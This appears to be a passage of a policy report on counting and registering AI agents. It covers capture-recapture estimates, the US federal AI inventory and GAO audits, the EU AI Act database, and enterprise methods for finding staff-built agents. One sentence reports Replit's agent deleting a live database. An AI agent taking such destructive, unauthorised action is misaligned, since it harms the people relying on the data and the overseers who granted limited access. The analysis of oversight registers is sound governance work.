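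### Estimating how many agents are missing

Researchers can use two incomplete lists to estimate roughly how many agents are missing from both. The method comes from ecology, where researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small.

For agents, let N be the unknown number that meet the definition. One list contains n₁ of them, the other contains n₂, and m agents appear on both. If the second list is like a random draw from all N agents, it should include about the same share of the first list as it does of the whole population:

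m / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N

Rearranging this gives

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one list has 60 agents, another has 50, and 20 agents are on both. The second list contains a third of the first (20 out of 60), so it probably contains about a third of all agents. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. Together the lists contain 90 different agents (60 + 50 − 20), which leaves about 60 on neither. By this estimate, the first list covers 40% of all agents and the second covers 33%.

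With lists this short, chance can change the estimate a lot. Even if there were 150 agents, two random lists of these sizes could plausibly share as few as 15 or as many as 25, giving estimates of 200 and 120 respectively.

A more serious problem is that the lists aren't random samples. Almost anyone compiling a list of agents will include ChatGPT Agent, and few will find a small company's agent for managing warehouse stock. Famous agents therefore appear on both lists more often than they would by chance, which makes m too large and the estimate too low.

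For example, suppose there are really 325 agents, of which 25 are famous and 300 are obscure:

| | Famous agents | Obscure agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Second list | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| On both lists | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| True total | 25 | 300 | 325 |

The combined figures are the same as before, so the formula again gives 150, less than half the true number. Most of the overlap comes from the famous agents, so it is a poor guide to how many obscure ones are missing.

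One remedy is to apply the formula to each group separately. This gives 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 famous agents and 40 × 30 / 4 = 300 obscure ones, which is correct in this invented case. With real lists, someone would have to decide which agents count as famous. An estimate based on four shared agents would also be very uncertain, since a fifth would lower it from 300 to 240.

Copying between lists has the same effect as fame. Both editions of the AI Agent Index drew on AIAgentsList.com, the first as a source and the second as a check, so an agent listed in that directory was more likely to appear in the Index. Researchers who want to use the formula would need to compile at least one list without looking at the other.

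Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If two lists use different names for the same product, researchers may miss the match. Even the AI Agent Index lists ByteDance's product as "Agent TARS" in its paper and "UI-TARS-desktop" on its website. Different entry rules also reduce the overlap. At least seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Manus, appear in both AgentPulse and the second edition of the Index. If the overlap were exactly seven, the formula would give about 214 agents (30 × 50 / 7). But much of AgentPulse consists of programming tools and frameworks that could not have qualified for the Index, so this figure doesn't estimate the number of agents under either definition.

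The formula also cannot account for agents that have no chance of appearing on either list. If a bank never mentions its internal agents in public, comparing public catalogues will not reveal them, however many there are. Casper and colleagues suggested that regulators or standards bodies could maintain their own indices of agents. A regulator with the legal power to demand information could at least ask the bank what it uses.

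## Government registers required by law

A public body with a legal duty to list its AI systems can't lawfully refuse, whereas a company can ignore an email from researchers. Governments have so far imposed such duties mainly on themselves. US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. Congress later put the requirement into law, and auditors have checked some of the lists. Private companies will also have to enter some of their products in the European Union's database.

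### How the US federal inventory works

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, sets the rules for each year's inventory. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required every agency to take part except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. An agency that used no AI had to tell OMB and post a notice on its website.

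The unit is the use case, a "specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" for an agency's work. An agency compiles its inventory as follows:

1. It collects its use cases, including those in development, in a pilot, in full operation or retired since the last inventory. It must include AI that it bought and AI inside larger products.
2. It leaves out AI in national security systems and AI for basic or applied research. Research stays in if it aims to produce an application for the agency, already influences decisions about people, or has an approved agreement to move into operation.
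3. It certifies certain common commercial uses collectively, unless they are high-impact.
4. It describes each remaining use case in up to 23 fields, such as its stage, its vendor, the problem it should solve, its outputs, and whether it involves personal data. Fully deployed high-impact uses have nine more fields, on matters such as testing, monitoring and appeals.
5. It sends the inventory to OMB and then publishes it, without any details that the law allows it to withhold. A wish to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment is not a valid reason to withhold anything.

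Agencies had to submit their 2025 registers to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. OMB told agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they were unsure about a use case.

### Finding the agents in the inventory

The federal definition of AI clearly covers agents. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* gives the definition, which includes "an intelligent software agent or embodied robot" that achieves goals by perceiving, planning and acting. An agency therefore can't leave out a use case because the system is an agent and not AI. It is much harder to tell which of the inventory's 3,611 entries are agents.

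One of the 23 fields is a multiple-choice question called "AI Classification". OMB's guidance doesn't list the choices, so it doesn't show whether agencies could select an agentic category. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a recount of OMB's data by a little-known website, sorts entries by topic, stage and impact but gives no figure for agents.

Readers can sometimes guess from an entry's name whether a system is an agent. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives three examples of high-impact uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs. "Summarization of Clinical Data" sounds like an assistant. "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement" seems to act by itself when it detects something suspicious, though it may follow fixed rules. "VA VoiceBot for Call Center Modernization" could be an agent if it changes veterans'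 appointments, but not if it only answers questions. Product names are no more reliable, since Government Executive found a version of Microsoft's Copilot in 102 use cases and Copilot products range from simple chat to agents.

The 2024 form had a more useful question, which required agencies to report whether their riskier tools could take action without human intervention, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. OMB dropped this question in 2025, along with questions about whether people knew they were dealing with AI and could opt out. The answers would not have reliably identified agents, because a spam filter acts without human intervention and a coding agent that asks before each command doesn't. But the question did cover autonomy, and OMB did not replace it with anything similar.

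Tracking trends requires a consistent category. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Producing a similar figure for agents would require all agencies to answer the same questions about them. For most purposes, it would probably be enough to ask whether the system can change records or send anything outside the agency, and whether a person approves each such action.

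### Coding agents in a list of office tools

OMB's list of common uses has 20 items. Most describe assistants that summarise reports, improve writing or transcribe meetings. The list also includes generating code, finding and booking travel, managing social media posts, and implementing security controls for information systems. An agency can report each item once, however many offices use it.

OMB's reason is that it isn't practical for agencies to report every instance of commercial AI separately. That is a good reason not to require 23 fields for a word processor's grammar suggestions. But the items on the list are tasks, and the software that performs them has changed. "Generating code" now covers coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex as well as tools that only suggest code. An agency can report both in the same row, even if one office uses only code suggestions and another lets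 a coding agent work on a live benefits database.

The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) shows what such a row looks like. It lists 11 common uses and no others. It names Microsoft 365 Copilot for generating code and SAP Concur for booking travel, each with 1–100 licences or users. Readers can look up what a named product is able to do, but they can't tell whether the software pays for a flight or leaves that to an employee, or which files it can change. The licence figures, which the Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* also provides, count people with access rather than agents, and one programmer with one licence may have several agents running at once.

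The exception for high-impact uses probably won't bring many of these agents into the main inventory. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for certain consequential decisions or actions. A coding agent that maintains a payment system doesn't decide anyone's claim, so an agency could easily conclude that its use isn't high-impact. Yet if the agent deleted a live database, as Replit's agent did, it could delay payments to thousands of people.

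The collective rows may cover a great deal of AI. In 2025, more than three quarters of the agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, which are the largest ones, reported giving at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot. OMB's Eric Ueland gave this figure at a conference in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some commercial chatbots now have agent modes. Agencies may well have turned these off, but the collective form would not show whether they had.

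### Why reports of the inventory's growth differ

Government Executive reported that the 2025 inventory had 3,611 use cases, 105% more than the year before, from 56 agencies. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis of the same inventory by the think tank Brookings, gives the increase as 69% and the number of agencies as 41.

The growth rates differ because they start from different totals for 2024. When OMB first published that year's inventory, in December 2024, it had about 1,700 entries. Several agencies were late, and OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had 2,133 entries by 23 January 2025. Government Executive used a total of 1,757, which appears to come from the early version:

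3,611 / 1,757 ≈ 2.06, an increase of about 105%

3,611 / 2,133 ≈ 1.69, an increase of about 69%

The lower figure is better because OMB was still updating the 2025 inventory in April 2026, so both years include late entries. Some reports combined the two figures. For example, Smith (2026), in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, gives the 2024 total as 2,133 and also describes the 2025 total as more than double.

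The agency counts probably differ because of the collective form. AI Analytics also found 41 agencies in OMB's file of individual use cases. An agency like the International Trade Commission, which had only common uses to report, submitted an inventory but would have no entries in that file. Fifteen such agencies would account for the difference, though neither report confirms this. The 2024 inventory also had 41 agencies. Brookings found that nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, so a similar number must have dropped off the list.

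Even the 69% figure overstates the growth in the government's use of AI. NASA's reported use cases rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started reporting research and development projects that it previously left out. Without NASA, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. The Department of Energy, whose total rose from 79 to 340, has also previously changed how it counts research.

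Many of the entries don't describe AI in everyday use. AI Analytics counted 1,040 use cases that were deployed, 1,479 in development or acquisition, 440 in pilots and 314 retired. The other 338 fall under none of these stages.

### What auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and the other three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information about every use they listed. The other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors, such as a missing life-cycle stage, and two agencies had listed systems they later decided were not AI.

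"Comprehensive" here refers to the details of the uses agencies reported. An agency could fill in every field for ten use cases and leave out an eleventh. To find missing uses, auditors need another source, such as contracts or interviews with staff.

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO reviewed the internal AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, and spoke with officials. The inventory had 126 active use cases in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Sixty-five of them were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research, so the public could see at most 61. More than a quarter of the 126 entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. Officials also told GAO about several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases, and even the full internal inventory listed none of them.

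GAO recommended that the tax agency identify all its contracts involving AI. Outsiders could try something similar by comparing the inventory with public records of government contracts. But FedScoop reports that in 2025 OMB stopped asking for contract identification numbers, which makes it harder to match the two. The form now asks for the vendor's name, which helps somewhat, but one vendor may have dozens of contracts with an agency.

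Following a use case from year to year is also difficult. OMB requires agencies to give each one an identifier and never reuse it, but lets them remove the identifiers from their public inventories. Some agencies don't maintain identifiers at all. Brookings had to match the 2024 and 2025 entries by agency and name, and succeeded for just over 1,000.

In a separate review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO found that the Small Business Administration had published no inventory before March 2026. Officials couldn't explain why, and cited poor documentation and staff turnover. According to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, the agency had used machine learning since at least 2021 to detect fraud in pandemic loan programmes, and had an internal list of 21 use cases in 2024. A failure to keep track of its AI use therefore doesn't fully explain why the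 agency published no inventory.

Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general found a fraud-detection pilot missing from the agency's published inventory. The inspector general recommended a process for collecting use cases from the whole agency and updating the inventory at least once a year. A year is a long time between updates for agents, since an office could start and end a pilot in that time.

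### Blank answers about high-impact uses

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required risk management information. AI Analytics found that, for any given safeguard, such as testing or independent review, about 71% of high-impact uses had no answer.

These figures measure different things. Brookings looked only at deployed uses and counted an entry if any required answer was missing. AI Analytics included all 445 high-impact uses, and some of its blanks are allowed because agencies don't have to answer these questions about pilots or systems in development. The Brookings figure is therefore better evidence of how widely agencies broke the rules, though it doesn't show how much was missing from each entry.

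An agency that left an answer blank may still have the safeguard in place. Only 16 of the 445 entries report an established process for appealing against the AI's output, but another 317 have no answer, and some of those systems may have an appeal process. Unlike the companies in the AI Agent Index, though, agencies were required to answer for deployed uses. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its safeguards in more detail the year before. She said the department might still have them, but the missing detail gave her much less confidence.

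These questions apply only to uses that an agency has decided are high-impact. In 2024, the extra questions covered uses that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The 2025 standard is whether AI is "the principal basis" for an outcome. The share of entries that agencies flagged fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, although the number rose from 351 to 445. Brookings found that 175 of the previously flagged uses it could match had kept the designation and 32 had lost it, including nine that the Department of Justice uses for law enforcement.

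Some agencies flagged few or none of their AI uses as high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services flagged two of 447, and the Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* reports none. The Department of Veterans Affairs flagged 215 of 367. Differences in the agencies' work explain some of the variation, but probably not all of it.

Agencies also decided after review that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, often on the grounds that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called this definition "extremely narrow". Friedler suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to determine.

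The difference matters for agents that need approval. Suppose an agent gathers a loan applicant's records, checks them against other databases, flags the application as potentially fraudulent and drafts a refusal, which an official sends with one click. The agent is clearly part of the process under Friedler's test, but under OMB's the agency could argue that the official's judgement is the principal basis for the decision, even if the official rarely overrides the agent. The Small Business Administration had a similar dispute over its fraud pilot, which the inspector general believed was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

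### The EU database

Article 49 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to register high-risk AI systems in a database before putting them on the market. These are systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, marking exams, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. Public authorities must also register their own use of these systems. Private employers and banks generally don't have to, so the database will show that an AI agent for recruitment exists but not how many companies use it.

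Whether an agent must be registered depends on its intended purpose:

| What the agent does | Where it would appear |
|---|---|
| Screens job applicants | public database |
| Sets the price of a person's health insurance | public database |
| Assesses visa applications for a border authority | non-public section of the database |
| Acts as a safety component in an electricity network | national register |
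| Pays claims on home insurance | nowhere |
| Books flights and hotels | nowhere |
| Edits a company's software and live customer data | nowhere |

The last three agents can all spend money or change important records, but Annex III doesn't list their purposes. The duty to register doesn't depend on whether a person or the system carries out the action, so the table would look the same if each agent only made recommendations. The registration form has fields for the intended purpose, the data the system uses and its operating logic, among other things, but no separate field for tools, write access or autonomy. A reader would have to find the agents by reading the descriptions.

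General-purpose agents are particularly difficult to register. ChatGPT's agent mode could screen job applicants, but OpenAI doesn't have to register it for that reason alone. If an employer gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, Article 25 can make the employer the legal provider, with the duty to register. A small firm that asks an agent to go through its applications and reject the weakest might not know this, and the database wouldn't show that an entry was missing.

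The Act also exempts some Annex III systems that pose little risk, such as those that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, provided they don't profile people. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that relies on this exemption must still register the system. These entries, like the 110 reclassified uses in the US inventory, would let outsiders question borderline decisions.

The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. They also postponed the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028, but Article 49 covers those systems only if their use is also listed in Annex III. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, with a later deadline for those meant for public authorities. Agents change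 often, so many would lose this exemption quickly, but providers may disagree with regulators about which changes are significant. The database is therefore unlikely to be complete before 2028, even for high-risk agents.

### Registers in Britain, the Netherlands and California

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is based on government policy rather than statute. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly, so it would not normally cover an internal coding agent. The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024, but a parliamentary committee reported that only 33 records were public by January 2025. Some departments had not published their records, so the low number is weak evidence that the definition was too narrow.

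The British form has no category for agents, but it has fields for how a tool fits into a decision and what people review. A careful answer would show whether the tool acts by itself. The answers are free text, so someone would have to read every record to count the agents.

The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, and it had more than 1,000 entries by 2025. Its scope is broad and includes software that follows fixed rules without machine learning. Participation has been largely voluntary, so a broad definition can evidently produce a long list even without a strict legal duty. The register records information about human involvement but, like the British one, doesn't separate agents from other systems, so a reader looking for agents has to search through many entries that describe simple calculations.

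California's inventory is the clearest example of an empty register. A 2023 law required the state's Department of Technology to inventory high-risk automated decision systems. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies and reported in 2025 that none of them used one. Yet California's prison system has used software that scores people's risk of reoffending, and its unemployment agency has used fraud scores to suspend payments.

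The law's wording doesn't seem to be the main cause. It covers systems that "assist or replace" human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which is broader than OMB's "principal basis" and close to the test Friedler prefers. But each body judged its own systems and could decide that a score was only one piece of information among many. Broader wording may therefore achieve little unless someone outside the agency checks the answers, as GAO did at the tax agency.

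The failed California bill SB 1106 would apparently have extended this inventory to agentic systems. An auditor can more easily check whether software can run code or make purchases than whether an official was right that a score had no significant effect.

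## Registers kept by organisations

The lists that governments and researchers compile depend partly on organisations knowing which agents they run. An organisation is well placed to find out because it can question its staff, read its logs and search its computers, but its list may still be incomplete.

### How organisations lose track of their agents

Staff can now build agents with little or no code. At least seven of the ten platforms that Ali and colleagues compared for a large bank offer a low-code, no-code or visual builder, or let people describe the agent they want in ordinary language. Vendors aim the simplest of these tools at "citizen developers", people outside the IT department who make their own software. A clerk who once had to ask IT for a program can now build an agent without telling IT.

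Suppliers also add agent functions to software that a company already uses, as OpenAI did when it gave ChatGPT subscribers an agent mode. The company signs no new contract, so nothing prompts a review. An assistant may gain the ability to send emails months after it passed a security check.

Agents used through personal accounts are even harder for an employer to detect. An employee can forward work documents to a private mailbox and have an agent process them there, on a service where the employer has no administrator and no logs.

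*Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) surveyed 2,000 technology executives, and more than two thirds said business units bypass the IT department to adopt AI. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it benefits if companies worry about this, but the executives had little reason to invent a problem that reflects badly on their own departments.

### Six ways to find them

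Companies can look for agents in several kinds of record, each with its own blind spots.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff declarations | agents that people know about, with their purpose | agents that staff hide, forget or call something else | chatbots and simple automations |
| Procurement and expense records | paid products and their suppliers | free tools, private purchases, functions added to old contracts | products that nobody uses, or whose agent functions are off |
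| Platform administration lists | every configuration on a platform the company manages | agents on any other platform | drafts, copies and abandoned tests |
| Identity and permission logs | outside programs with access to company accounts | agents that work through an employee's own browser session, or without company accounts | calendar tools, backup programs and other ordinary software |
| Network traffic | connections from company networks to AI services | agents that run entirely on a supplier's servers | people chatting with an assistant |
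| Scans of devices and code | agent software on company computers, and AI code libraries in company programs | cloud agents and private devices | unused libraries and old experiments |

For example, suppose a claims handler at the insurance company with 200 agent configurations on one platform opens a personal account with a different online agent builder and pays the 20 euros a month herself. She connects the agent, which nobody else knows about, to her work mailbox and to a shared spreadsheet that the finance department uses to pay repair firms. Every hour the agent reads new invoices, enters the amounts in the spreadsheet, and emails any firm that forgot to give a claim number.

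On the insurer's yearly questionnaire, she answers that she doesn't use AI agents, because she thinks of hers as a clever mail filter. She might have answered differently if asked whether any software sends messages or changes records for her. Procurement has no record of the agent either, since she pays for it herself. If she had claimed the money back, it would probably appear as a "software subscription" among hundreds of others. The administration list shows only the 200 configurations on the insurer's own platform.

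The permission log contains a lead. To connect her mailbox, the claims handler clicked "allow" on a screen listing the permissions the builder requested, and the insurer's identity system recorded that an outside program may read and send her mail and edit her files. But the log names only the builder, so the security team can't tell whether she has made one agent, five or none. Many harmless programs also have similar access.

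The insurer's network records show that she visited the builder's website from her office laptop, but a colleague who only read about the product would leave a similar record. The agent's hourly traffic passes between the builder's servers and the mail provider's without crossing the insurer's network. A scan of her laptop doesn't find the agent either, because she didn't install any software.

Only one of the six methods gives a useful lead, and someone still has to ask her about it. Other methods would work if the story were slightly different. If she had run an open-source agent on her work laptop, the scan could find the software, and the network records might show regular calls to a language model at three in the morning. If she had forwarded the invoices to a private mailbox, the permission log would be empty, but the mail server would probably show the forwarding.

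Permission logs are probably the best place to start, because an agent usually needs access to a company account before it can change the company's records. The main exception is an agent that operates a browser where the employee is already logged in. Its actions look like hers, so the company has to rely on a scan or on her reporting it. Some companies block all outside connections until an administrator approves them. This would have stopped the claims handler's first attempt, but it might also have led her to use a private mailbox, where the insurer could see less.

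### A minimal record

Once the insurer has found the agent, ten facts are enough to show who is responsible for it, what it can do and whether anyone has checked it recently. Each deployment needs its own record.

| Field | Entry for the claims handler's agent | What makes the entry out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | the claims handler | she changes jobs |
| Purpose | enter repair costs from invoices | she adds a task to its instructions |
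| Model | whichever one the builder uses, with its version | the supplier replaces it |
| Tools | mailbox, spreadsheet editor | she connects another service |
| Permissions | read and send all her mail, edit all her files | she or an administrator changes its access |
| Autonomy level | L5 | she changes a setting |
| Data | customers' names and addresses, repair costs | a new kind of document arrives |
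| Approval points | none | she changes a setting |
| Date last checked | 3 December 2026 | time passes |
| Retirement | decide by June 2027; then remove access and delete stored mail | the date passes and nobody acts |

Comparing the agent's purpose with its permissions shows that it needs only one mail folder and one spreadsheet but can read the whole mailbox, including medical reports from injured customers. The approval field also shows that a forged invoice sent by email could be paid without anyone looking at it.

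The recorded tools, permissions and approval settings go out of date fastest, because the owner can change any of them in seconds without telling anyone. The recorded model is the next to go out of date. Executives in the IBM Institute for Business Value's technology survey put the average useful life of an AI model at roughly 14 months. If companies replaced their models at a steady rate, about 86% of entries (12 out of 14) would name an old model after a year without updates to the register.

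Owners and purposes tend to change more slowly, but an outdated owner's name can do more damage to a register than an outdated model name. If the claims handler moves to another department and leaves the agent running, nobody who receives a complaint about it will know what it was meant to do. It makes sense to copy permissions and tools automatically from the identity system every night and to ask people only for what software can't supply, such as the purpose and the reason for each approval point.

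IBM's researchers recommend a similar but shorter record, covering what a company has deployed, who owns it, what it accesses and how the company monitors it. They would deploy an agent only if it is "registered, owned, observable, and stoppable". Their list leaves out purpose and retirement, so it is hard to tell whether an agent is doing more than its owner intended or should no longer be running. But it would show whether anyone monitors the agent between checks, which a date alone doesn't.

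Retired agents should stay in the register for a while, marked as retired. A repair firm may dispute an insurer's payment months after the claims handler has switched the agent off, and the insurer will then need to know that an agent entered the amount.

### The 18% figure and where it comes from

*AI in motion* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) reports that 18% of organisations have a complete, current register of their AI systems. Articles about AI governance often cite this finding. IBM worked with the Dubai Future Foundation to survey 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries in late 2025 and early 2026, all of them responsible for AI strategy, delivery or governance.

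*AI in motion* doesn't print the question that the executives answered. It reports that 18% keep a "complete AI inventory" in one passage and a "current inventory" in another. A list could fit one description but not the other, for example if it was complete but a year old. The figure also covers AI in general, which the study counts as models, assistants, agents and workflows. An organisation with a good list of its agents could therefore still answer no because it hadn't listed every chatbot.

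Later accounts have made the figure more specific. Enterprise DNA (2026), a company that offers AI courses, attributes it to IBM's separate survey of technology executives and restates it as the share of organisations with a "current, complete inventory of the agents running inside their walls". It also reports that large companies will have more than 1,600 agents each by the end of 2026, but IBM's respondents expected to reach that number by 2027.

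IBM has a commercial interest in the result, because *AI in motion* argues that companies need platforms to coordinate and govern their AI, and IBM sells such platforms. This doesn't make the 18% figure wrong, and the true share may even be lower. Executives can't know about agents that nobody has found, so some of those who believe their register is complete are probably mistaken.

The survey of technology executives is larger and does define an AI agent, as a system that can "initiate, coordinate, or execute multi-step actions with limited human intervention". The organisations are mostly big, with about 33,500 employees on average, so the results are weak evidence about small firms. The respondents expected to have an average of 1,661 agents each by 2027, 38% more than at the time of the survey, which implies about 1,200 then. But 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than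 IT could track. Respondents who can't track their agents are unlikely to have counted them accurately, so the average is probably a mixture of platform totals and guesses.

The overall increase of 38% is also puzzling, because the same survey gives expected growth of 60% to 87% across regions, and the overall figure would normally fall within that range. IBM may have calculated the two differently, for example by averaging each company's growth rate for one and comparing total numbers for the other.

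Counts of incidents depend even more on what a company can detect. In its press release on the survey, IBM (2026) reports an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in the past year, counting anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. The claims handler's agent could have entered wrong amounts for months without adding to the insurer's total if nobody corrected them. A company that improves its register may therefore report more incidents at first, even if its agents behave no worse.

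Surveys of adoption have similar weaknesses. Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI* cites a news report about an international study, which found that 60% of Australian respondents already use agentic AI. The institute's definition excludes software that only automates predefined tasks, but the respondents may have used a looser one. One of the paper's sponsors, Diligent, sells governance software.

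Independent audits are better evidence than these surveys because an auditor checks the register against other sources. For instance, the GAO learned of contractors' AI tools that were missing from the US tax agency's internal inventory, which an executive there might well have called complete in a survey.

### Banks' registers of statistical models

Banks have kept registers like this the longest. They use statistical models to estimate, for example, whether a borrower will repay or how much a portfolio could lose, and a faulty model can cost them a lot of money. In guidance published in 2011, US regulators told banks to keep information on every model in use, under development or recently retired.

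The regulators replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It calls a model inventory "common industry practice" and says that an effective one holds enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together. It mentions models in use or under development, but no longer those that have been retired. The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

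A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their own risk management to decide what controls these systems need. KPMG (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on AI models, including agentic AI, so the exclusion may not last.

For now, the guidance can cover only part of a single process. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to score loan applications and an agent to read the scores, request missing documents and send refusals. The scoring model belongs in the inventory because it turns data into a numerical estimate. The agent falls outside the guidance, even though it is the part that writes to customers. To understand the whole process, the bank would have to list the agent anyway and link the two entries.

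Several of the banks' practices would suit a register of agents. The guidance advises banks to look at risks that arise when several models share data or assumptions, and a company could check how many of its agents rely on the same language model. Banks also remain responsible for testing models they buy, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. They normally test a model before its first use, and if an urgent need prevents this, they limit its use or watch it more closely.

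But a specialist team usually maintains a statistical model and changes it through a formal process, while a claims handler can change an agent by ticking a box. A review schedule designed for credit models would therefore leave an agent's entry wrong for most of the year. The guidance also defines model risk in terms of decisions that people or businesses make from a model's output, but an agent may act on its output before anyone has made a decision.

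On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) adds that firms may adapt their approach to their own level of risk.

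In March 2026, while the guidelines were still a draft, MAS published a more detailed handbook, written with help from a consortium of 24 financial firms and other organisations. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* lists three tasks from the handbook's section on managing risk: identifying where a firm uses AI, assessing how much each use matters, and building an inventory.

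*Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (CNA, 2026) reports that financial institutions in Singapore will also be accountable for AI that other companies supply as part of their services. A bank therefore has good reason to ask its suppliers about any agent functions they add to existing software. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs for agentic AI, so more specific rules may follow.

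### Registering every agent or only the risky ones

The main argument for registering every agent is that nobody knows which ones are risky until someone has examined them. The claims handler would have described hers as a harmless filter, so she would have had no reason to mention it under a rule that covered only high-risk agents. An agent's risk also changes, since one that only summarises invoices needs just one new permission to start paying them.

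Filling in the records may be cheaper than it sounds, although cost is the usual objection to keeping a register. If each record takes an hour to write and 15 minutes to check every quarter, a company with 1,200 agents, about the average that IBM's survey implies, would need 2,400 hours in the first year. That is roughly a year and a half of one person's work, a small expense for an organisation with more than 30,000 employees. Tracing owners and following up false leads would take longer than filling in the records. Staff would also lose more time than that if they had to wait for permission to use an agent that saves them an hour a day.

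Those delays encourage evasion. If declaring an agent means a 40-question form and a six-week wait, many people won't declare theirs, especially if the agent breaks a rule. If the register covers only agents above a risk threshold, most staff have less to do, so more of them may cooperate. But owners can then avoid registering an agent by describing it as less important than it is or by dividing its work among several agents that each fall below the threshold.

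Under the US guidance, banks may handle models they consider immaterial more lightly, by identifying them and watching for conditions that would make them material. Companies could similarly keep a short entry for every agent, with its owner, tools, permissions and date last checked, mostly copied from the identity system. Only agents above a threshold would need the full record and a review.

The threshold should depend on facts that someone other than the owner can check, such as whether the agent can move money, contact people outside the company, change records that others rely on, or read sensitive data. The claims handler's agent would qualify on at least three of these. Many harmless assistants that can read a whole mailbox would also qualify, so the company might have to narrow their permissions before the threshold became useful. This seems a better compromise than keeping a full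 record for every agent or keeping none for agents that someone has judged unimportant.

How an organisation treats people who come forward also affects whether others do. Chris Pesola, a chief information officer quoted by IBM, says that "the goal isn't to eliminate shadow IT" (technology that staff use without the IT department's approval) but to make it visible and help teams get what they need. If the insurer helped the claims handler move her agent to the company platform, with access to one folder and an approval step before each entry, her colleagues would have less reason to hide theirs. If it switched the agent off instead, staff would probably report fewer agents in the next questionnaire, however many they were really using.

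Either kind of register can give false assurance. A board that sees 1,200 entries may assume there are no other agents, and a board that sees an empty list of high-risk agents may assume there is no high risk. To help correct this, the security team could pick random entries from the permission log every few months, investigate them until it has confirmed 50 agents, and count how many were already in the register. If 40 were, the register covers about 80% of the agents that appear in the log, give or take 11 percentage points. The board should see that percentage beside the total number of entries, with a warning that it leaves out agents with no company permissions, such as one that works from a private mailbox.
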